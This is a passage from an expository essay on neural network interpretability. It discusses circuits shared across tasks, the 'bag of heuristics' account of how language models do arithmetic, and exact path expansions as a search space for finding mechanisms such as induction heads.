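A circuit that several tasks share can still explain how the network does each one, just as a calculator's adding circuit explains how it adds both tax returns and cricket scores. Two tasks can also use the same MLP blocks along different paths, which a list of components would not show. But this argument needs an account of what the shared parts do in each task, and neither scoring method provides one. Addition was the only task with a distinctive set of components. Deleting the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

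### Networks of many small rules

So far, a long list of terms has counted against an explanation. Some networks may have nothing shorter to offer.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a collection of MLP neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern. For 152 + 77, one neuron might promote results between 200 and 290, which leaves 91 candidates. Another might promote results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and only 18 of the 91 also fit that pattern. A third, for results that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, cuts them to six. Each neuron adds a little to the logits of the numbers that fit its pattern, and all three raise the logit of the right answer, 229.

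A sum is the natural form here because the rules are nearly separate members of a real ensemble and don't come from a product of a few factors. The rules also seem fairly stable. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared the same problems written in symbols, in words and as code, and found that the neurons' heuristics largely matched across the three in several Llama models, though less so for division.

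*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* lists neurons that clearly affect the answers but fit none of its named patterns. They may follow rules that nobody has recognized yet. The list of rules can also be long, even when the largest ones are easy to name. Suppose there are 10,000 rules, and the k-th largest contributes in proportion to 1/k. Naming the top ten would then explain 30% of what the network does, and naming the top hundred would explain 53%, but reaching 90% would take about 3,750.

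Such a list might get shorter if the rules are related. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that some of the heuristics are fragments of circuits that each handle one digit. A number's remainder after division by 5 narrows down its last digit, and a range such as 200 to 290 gives its first. If this is right, thousands of rules reduce to a few digit circuits plus any rules that don't fit them. The evidence is a small, qualitative look at individual neurons, so the idea is promising but not established.

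### The expansion as a search space

An exact rewriting can help explain a network because it gives researchers a complete list of terms to examine. To explain induction heads, Elhage and colleagues needed one of the 169 terms in the expansion of an attention score. They could find it because the expansion listed it alongside all the alternatives.

A complete list also helps researchers find routes they didn't expect. In the textbook induction head, the second attention block reads the current state and the output of the first attention block directly. Gibson and colleagues tested all 23 edges and found that in their models this information travels mainly through the first MLP, which the textbook account leaves out. If they had tested only the expected edges, they could easily have concluded that their models had no induction head.

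How well this works depends on the size of the list and on having a sensible way to rank it. A researcher can test 23 edges, but not the 10¹⁷ paths of a model the size of GPT-2 small. Where blocks are nonlinear, the ranking also depends on how a path's contribution is defined.

A complete list of terms is also limited because it does not show the factors that generate them. Expanding (1 + a₁)(1 + a₂) … (1 + a₂₀) gives about a million terms, but the 20 factors are not among them. Someone searching the list can discover the factors only by noticing that the same few numbers recur in different terms.
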